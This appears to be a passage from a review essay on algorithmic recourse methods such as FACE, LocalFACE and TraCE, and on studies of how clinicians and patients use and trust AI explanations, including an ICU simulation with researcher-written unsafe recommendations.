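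Wachter and colleagues had deliberately avoided using a causal model. They argued that an accurate one is hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that a counterfactual also helps people check their records for mistakes. That defence works if our applicant is contesting a wrongly recorded income, since she doesn't need to know how people come to earn more, but it is weaker if she wants advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) treats "If your annual income were $10,000 higher, your loan would have been approved" as an explanation of a refusal, not as a recommendation. The statement doesn't include an action that would raise her income, or what else would change if she took it.

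Adding a causal diagram does not fully solve this. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) constructs two imaginary worlds with the same diagram, in which an action affects an intermediate factor and that factor affects the decision. The same action gets a particular person approved in the first world but not in the second, and no observation or experiment could reveal which world she is in. An experiment on a training course, for instance, can show how many people earn more afterwards, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without the course. The paper also argues that what would have happened to this exact person is not necessarily the right standard for practical advice. That seems reasonable, since doctors prescribe treatments without knowing exactly how each patient will respond. But the bank should then present its advice as a chance of success, because a single counterfactual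 sounds like a guarantee.

Explicit rules can exclude some impossible advice, but a method that applies them may change the prediction less often. In a case study in *PACE* (2026), a random search changed the prediction in 78% of cases and DiCE in 74%, but only 3% and 4% of their suggestions, respectively, satisfied the rules of the domain. PACE searches only among changes that satisfy those rules, so all its suggestions were plausible, but it changed the prediction in only 24% of cases.

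People in unusual situations are the most likely to receive no advice. FACE cannot link someone to the network if no past customer is within the distance threshold. The insurance applicant with a severe disability, whom the method was partly meant to protect, may well be one of these people. Receiving no advice is better than receiving insulting advice, but she still has no recourse, and an average over the people who did get advice would not include her. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) therefore reports the share of people who receive at least one feasible option. A feasible option must change the prediction, respect the limits on what can change and agree with any available causal rules.

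### Using less of the data

FACE also needs the bank's customer records, because it builds its map from them. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that the memory used by CARLA's version grows with the square of the number of records, and so runs it on a sample. With 150,000 customers, there are over 11 billion pairs. A smaller map saves memory but has fewer routes. FACE also raises a privacy concern, because the target it recommends is somebody's actual record.

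Small, Clark and colleagues (2023) responded with LocalFACE, which they introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*. It looks at only part of the data, in three stages:

1. **Explore.** Starting from the person, look up the nearest records, move towards one that the model scores highly and that is not too far away, and repeat until the model gives the desired result. Each move also takes account of the direction of recent moves.
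2. **Exploit.** Build a small network of records between the person and this target, favouring those that lie in the right direction and in dense regions. Two records can be far apart and still get a link, as long as the space between them is dense enough.
3. **Enhance.** Find the cheapest route through the small network.

The last two stages have a flaw as printed. One of the two weighting rules multiplies a link's length by the average density along it. The route with the lowest total weight would then favour the less dense of the permitted links, whereas FACE favours denser ones.

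Small and colleagues tried LocalFACE on a model that predicts whether intensive care patients are ready for discharge. It found a route for each of the 2,806 patients in the test set, taking 0.45 seconds on average and looking up 50 neighbouring records at a time. The three routes they discuss in detail used between 1.3% and 5.2% of the training data.

Finding a route for everyone improves on FACE, but some of the routes were impossible to follow. One included a shorter stay in intensive care than the patient had already had. It also briefly put the patient back on a breathing tube. Small and colleagues point out that real patients do sometimes go back on a breathing tube, and that the shorter stay might still prompt a doctor to think again. Both points are fair, but they support using the route as material for reflection, not as a treatment plan.

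Small and colleagues argue that LocalFACE improves privacy, but they did not test how much an outsider could learn about patients from its explanations. Although the method retrieves fewer records, someone must still hold an index of the whole dataset for it to search, and the points in its network are real patients' records.

### Scoring progress towards a target

A person who follows advice does so over months, and may want to know whether she is getting anywhere. In *TraCE*, Clark, Small and colleagues (2023) use counterfactuals as a yardstick for this. At each step they compare the change that took place with the change that would have led to the target. The score is

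$$S=\lambda R_1+(1-\lambda)R_2,$$

where $R_1$ is the cosine of the angle between the two changes (1 for the right direction, −1 for the opposite one) and $R_2$ reflects how close the person came to the best point she could have reached in the direction she took. They set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so direction dominates.

Suppose our applicant's target is four units of income away, and she gains one unit of income but also moves one unit in a feature that doesn't need to change. She is 45 degrees off course, so $R_1\approx0.71$. With $R_2\approx0.89$, her score is about 0.73. If she had moved only a hundredth as far in the same direction, she would still have scored about 0.71. A high score therefore indicates that she is heading the right way, but gives little indication of how far she has got.

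Clark and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 hospital stays, half ending with the patient going home and half with the patient dying. At each point they compared the patient with three similar records of people who went home and three of people who died. The average score was 0.082 for the survivors and −0.030 for those who died. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about as large as the typical spread within the groups, so many patients would be hard to assign to either group by their score. Because the targets came from real outcomes and not from the classifier, the score tracks patients but does not explain any model's prediction.

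A second test compared 34 countries' development from 2015 to 2022 with five published scenarios for the century. Most of the 15 countries whose results the paper shows were closest to the scenario with heavy fossil fuel use. Clark and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and warn that different weights on the features would give different results.

### When the target moves

All these methods assume that the model will be the same when the person comes back, but banks retrain their models. Ahmed and colleagues took seven methods designed to cope with retraining and tested their advice on a neural network trained on a different version of a German credit dataset. Between 34% and 100% of the successful counterfactuals still worked, depending on the method.

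The advice itself can lead to retraining. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) observes that existing methods typically aim to change the model's prediction without considering whether the action benefits the person. If the model gives lower scores to people with three credit cards and our applicant closes one of hers, she may get the loan without being any more likely to repay it. When enough people do this, the model becomes less accurate, the bank replaces it and the old advice stops working. Paying off debt is safer advice if it also makes her better able to repay the loan, but establishing that requires a causal claim about repayment, not about the model.

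Even with an unchanged scoring model, our applicant could follow the advice and still be refused if the bank has a fixed number of loans to give. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies what happens when many refused applicants improve their scores at once and the cut-off rises. He proposes choosing both who receives a recommendation and what score they should aim for. Setting a separate target for each person made the advice more likely to remain valid, but people had to do more to follow it. Our applicant might have to pay off £8,000 when £6,000 would be enough today.

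## What clinicians and patients need, and whether explanations earn trust

A route through past patients' records is useful only if a clinician can act on it, and intensive care staff have little time to study one. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), with Santos-Rodriguez as senior author, asked some of these staff what they would want from AI decision support in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*. Four nurses and three resident doctors from a large teaching hospital in Bristol joined one of two online group interviews of about 35 minutes each. Staffing problems kept consultants, the most senior doctors, from taking part. The researchers labelled each relevant passage of the transcripts by topic and grouped the labels into three themes. In October 2026 the journal *JMIR Human Factors* accepted a revised version, *Exploring the Requirements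 of Clinicians for Transparent and Trustworthy Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2026), whose title no longer mentions explainable AI.

One theme is that decisions in intensive care rely on many factors. One nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80, which is normal for most people, is abnormal for certain patients. Staff are slower to discharge someone who keeps coming back than someone recovering from a first operation. They stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient, because the data may not capture how much attention a delirious person needs. They also have to find a bed on a ward with enough staff, which depends on the day of the week.

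A method such as LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the features the model receives. If the model has no data on delirium, even a perfectly faithful explanation of "ready for discharge" will leave out delirium, which may be the reason a nurse would refuse. The explanation could still help the nurse by showing that delirium isn't among the factors behind the prediction.

Another theme is that decisions about such complicated patients are hard to share. Colleagues catch what a clinician has missed, such as a drug or an abnormal blood test, but the team changes every shift and newcomers need time to get to know the patient.

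The remaining theme concerns decision support itself. One doctor was "really uncomfortable" with a system that recommended an action, and preferred to see the data and decide. Another would have less trust in a system that kept repeating that a patient was ready for discharge than in one that listed the factors in favour. From these discussions, Clark and colleagues drew four recommendations:

1. **Layer the detail.** Put a short summary in the software that staff already use, and let them click through for more.
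2. **Add context.** Show the explanation alongside the patient's history, what staff have seen at the bedside and practical matters such as free beds.
3. **Prompt independent thought.** Offer suggestions with evidence instead of instructions.
4. **Help staff share information.** Present the patient's state in a form that suits handovers, for example by organ system.

Jung and Zerlik also found that layering helped balance transparency against information overload in intensive care. Their evaluation suggested that nurses prefer concise insights they can act on, while physicians benefit from more detail.

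The Bristol participants thought that colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". But one doctor worried that after seeing three options, he or she would think only about those and miss a fourth. Showing evidence without listing options might avoid this, though the selection of evidence would still direct attention to some possibilities over others. The interviews can't show which format leads to better decisions, because the seven participants could only say what they expected to do.

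### What people with diabetes asked for

People with type 1 diabetes have to inject insulin and adjust the dose to their food, exercise and health, which can mean hundreds of decisions a day. In *Co-designing opportunities for Human-Centred Machine Learning* (2023), Stawarz, Katz and colleagues, including Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, worked with 15 people who have the condition, through interviews and six workshops over nine months.

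The participants wanted help when they were ill, travelling across time zones or otherwise outside their routine. The researchers had assumed that people would want machine learning to help with everyday decisions, but participants already had rules they trusted for ordinary days. Machine learning needs past data, and people have little data on situations they seldom face. Stawarz and colleagues therefore suggest simpler tools for some of these cases, such as checklists, systems of hand-written rules, and alerts that flag an unusual reading without predicting what comes next.

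Participants also wanted to be able to reject advice and give a reason, such as "No, because I'm ill". The app could then keep data from the illness apart from their usual data. In one storyboard, the app suggests the wrong insulin dose and the user's blood sugar drops too low on the way to the gym. The group accepted this as part of the app's learning, but they might be less forgiving of a real episode, which can be dangerous. Most participants were white men with long experience of diabetes, and none was newly diagnosed. One of them thought a newly diagnosed person could find such an app very helpful, so the preference for help only in unfamiliar situations may not hold for everyone.

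Ayobi, Stawarz and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Explanations as Boundary Objects*, interviewed eight of the participants about how one workshop had explained machine learning to them. A researcher had compared learning from rewards to giving a dog a cookie for good behaviour, and one participant remarked that cookies are not a reward for diabetics. Another looked at a graph that marked unusual blood sugar readings and wanted to know why they had happened, so that he could deal with them. A surrogate or a counterfactual can explain why the model marked those readings, but not what happened in his body or his day to cause them. Participants said they needed some knowledge of machine learning to trust it, even if they never understood its inner workings.

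### What Santos-Rodriguez has said about trust

In 2020, Santos-Rodriguez spoke about trust in the University of Bristol's *Exceptional Bristol researcher awarded Turing AI Fellowship to deliver world-class AI research*. He discussed annotations and didn't mention explanations. Annotations are the labels that people attach to data, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. He said that AI increasingly relies on annotations that nobody can trace and whose quality is hard to assess. He hoped that annotations could let people and machines "interact in more meaningful ways", and that this would lead to "robust and trustworthy systems".

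The rest of the press release, which mentions building "trust and transparency" and people understanding the effect of their feedback, is in the university's words. He doesn't say in any interview that is easy to find online that explanation is what makes AI trustworthy, though he may have said so in a talk or in evidence to an official body.

Santos-Rodriguez is concerned with annotations, which explanations of a model can easily leave out. If doctors mislabelled many of the training scans, a faithful explanation would accurately describe a model that had learned their mistakes. The diabetes participants' wish to tell an app "I'm ill" fits his idea of two-way interaction well, because that message is an annotation with a clear source and meaning.

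The link between explanation and trust appears in joint work and in writing by his colleagues. Clark and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the complexity of AI models raises concerns about trustworthiness, and that explainable AI aims to help people understand the models' decisions. The 2026 version of their study concludes that decision support must be transparent in its recommendations to improve trust. On a 2025 project blog, in his own voice, Clark expects his research to help hospitals adopt AI safely, because it will make the technology "more transparent and trustworthy". None of these sources sets out the reasoning step by step, but it seems to be this:

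1. People cannot check a system whose reasons are hidden.
2. Explanations let them check it.
3. Checking produces trust that the system deserves.

### Checking advice without knowing the reasons

People can often check advice without knowing the reasons for it if they can work out an answer themselves. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an Imperial College London experiment in which 38 intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of two drugs. A screen then showed recommended doses, and the physician could revise the prescription. The recommendations were presented as an AI system's, but the researchers had written them and made two of the six unsafe.

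The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and 29% of the safe ones, if a machine were about to carry them out. They would either stop the recommendation or ask for a senior opinion in 92% of the unsafe cases. This fits what a Bristol doctor expected, which was that the team would note wrong advice and "respectfully ignore it". The doctor didn't think this would be a big problem for trust. However, the unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that the result may therefore overstate how well physicians stop bad advice. It also doesn't show whether physicians would still trust the system after receiving bad advice.

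A Norwegian project had a similar result. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, spent 18 months following the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers' attempts to explain the model's inner workings did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction worked better, because clinicians could compare it with their own assessment. Only three clinicians and nine infants took part in the testing, and the clinicians saw each prediction after they had decided on treatment.

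A model's hidden reasons matter more when its output looks fine, as the newsgroup classifier's did, and when people have no answer of their own to compare it with. The loan applicant doesn't know how likely she is to repay compared with the bank's other customers. A person with diabetes who falls ill abroad may have no rule that applies. So people may be least able to check advice when they most want it. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports something similar from interviews with 14 Australian intensive care clinicians, who valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases and for building initial trust. Explanations became less important as clinicians grew familiar with a tool.

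### Whether people use explanations to check

In the Imperial simulation, the screen showed four explanations alongside each recommendation. One listed the five most influential features, and another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of death. If physicians use explanations to catch bad advice, one might expect them to look at the explanations more when the advice is unsafe.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the 19 physicians whose eye movements the tracking glasses could record. The study counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot. The AI screen as a whole drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The explanations drew an average of 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance.

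The explanations attracted a quarter more attention when the advice was unsafe (94 against 75), and Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out a real difference. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that physicians turned to the explanations for help, and only weak evidence that they didn't. The usual summary, that unsafe advice attracted more attention and its explanations did not, leaves out this uncertainty. The physicians saw all four explanations at once, so the study cannot separate their effects. No real model produced the advice, so the explanations couldn't show how one had gone wrong. These 19 physicians were among the 38 in the other Imperial paper, so the two papers are not independent tests.

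Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether they use it. The physicians gave the explanations an average usefulness score of 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. This is a reason for caution about studies such as *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026), in which clinicians judged one kind of heatmap the most useful for decisions about intubation. Their judgement is helpful for designing a screen, but it doesn't show that the heatmap helps them spot an error.

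Other studies do suggest that people check when the explanation gives them something to check against. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports this for chest X-rays. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists a tool that showed how a patient's risk had changed over time and which factors mattered most. The clinicians could click on a factor to see its history. Senior clinicians did this more and used it to challenge the model, while juniors used the tool to organise their own analysis.

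The clearest benefit comes from sleep medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight professionals mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, sometimes with help from a black-box system and sometimes with help from a transparent version that explained its suggestions. When they used the help to review scoring they had already done, the transparent version improved their median performance at finding disruptions by about 30% compared with the black box. It also took longer. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

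The explanations may not have caused the improvement. Transparency in the study also included the model's confidence and the threshold it used, and a confidence score could help a reviewer decide where to look without giving any reasons. The AI alone did better than unaided experts when Kraft and colleagues judged both by the standard used to train it, so a professional could improve on that measure simply by accepting more of its suggestions. Still, it seems sensible to score the recording before seeing the AI's answer, because the reviewer then has an answer to compare with it, much as the Imperial physicians did.

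### Trust felt and trust deserved

Trust in a system is well placed to the extent that people rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Rosenbacke (2024), in a review of how explanations affect clinicians' trust, warns that trusting wrong advice too much or correct advice too little can harm accuracy. An explanation that makes everyone more trusting would lead them to accept more correct advice, but also more wrong advice.

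This appears to have happened to lay people in a study of skin disease. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Explanations helped the lay people when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong. According to Digital Health Insights, explanations often made participants more confident whether or not the AI was right, although trained clinicians were much harder to mislead. The lead author, Orson Xu, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Explanations made the lay people feel more trust without helping them tell good advice from bad.

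Experts can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, clinicians felt more confident in their diagnoses and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The lower workload is a benefit in a busy hospital, but the extra confidence is harder to call one.

Too little trust is also a problem, which the headline result from Imperial can hide. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are unsafe, and physicians stop them at the rates in the simulation. They would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations, but also about 26 of the 90 safe ones, so about three-quarters of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Some of those refusals might be justified, since a safe dose isn't always the best one, but a useful explanation should help physicians reject fewer safe recommendations as well as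 accept fewer unsafe ones.

Checking can justify trust only if the explanation accurately describes the model, and a plausible list of factors may come from a surrogate that fits the model badly. Rahman showed clinicians two explanations of the same alert. In one case, the main factor in the first explanation matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and none of the factors in the second did. The clinicians didn't much mind such conflicts as long as the alert was accurate. That is reasonable if the alert only prompts them to examine the patient. But all the alerts were correct, so the exercise could not test whether a misleading explanation would lead clinicians to accept a false alarm.

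The same attitude suggests that clinicians base their trust largely on whether a system turns out to be right. People with diabetes took a similar view. When a researcher asked how they would come to trust an app, one participant answered, "Keep doing it until you trust it." Repeated use gives them direct evidence of reliability, which an explanation of a single prediction cannot. But this evidence accumulates slowly and helps least in rare situations such as illness or travel. An explanation may be most useful in those situations, but their unfamiliarity also makes it hard for a person to notice when the explanation is wrong.

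### The planned Bristol experiment

Only about 5% of explanation evaluations involve real users doing real tasks, according to Kraft and colleagues. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies and concludes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanations and still have to show that explanations are useful in practice.

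Clark, working with Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and local intensive care doctors, has designed an experiment to measure how clinicians use explanations. It will compare established explanation techniques and record how quickly and accurately clinicians interpret the results. Participants will also fill in a questionnaire. Eye tracking will show which parts of an explanation they look at longest, and wearable devices will record signals of mental effort such as heart rate. At the time of the 2025 blog post, the team was preparing a pilot at the Bristol Digital Futures Institute.

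Combining these measures is a good response to the gap between what physicians in the Imperial study rated useful and what they looked at. But the published plan doesn't mention giving clinicians a mixture of right and wrong predictions. Without one, the experiment could show which explanations clinicians understand fastest, but not whether those explanations help them decide when to trust the model. The team will also need to recruit more people than it expects to analyse, since eye tracking produced usable data for only half the physicians at Imperial.
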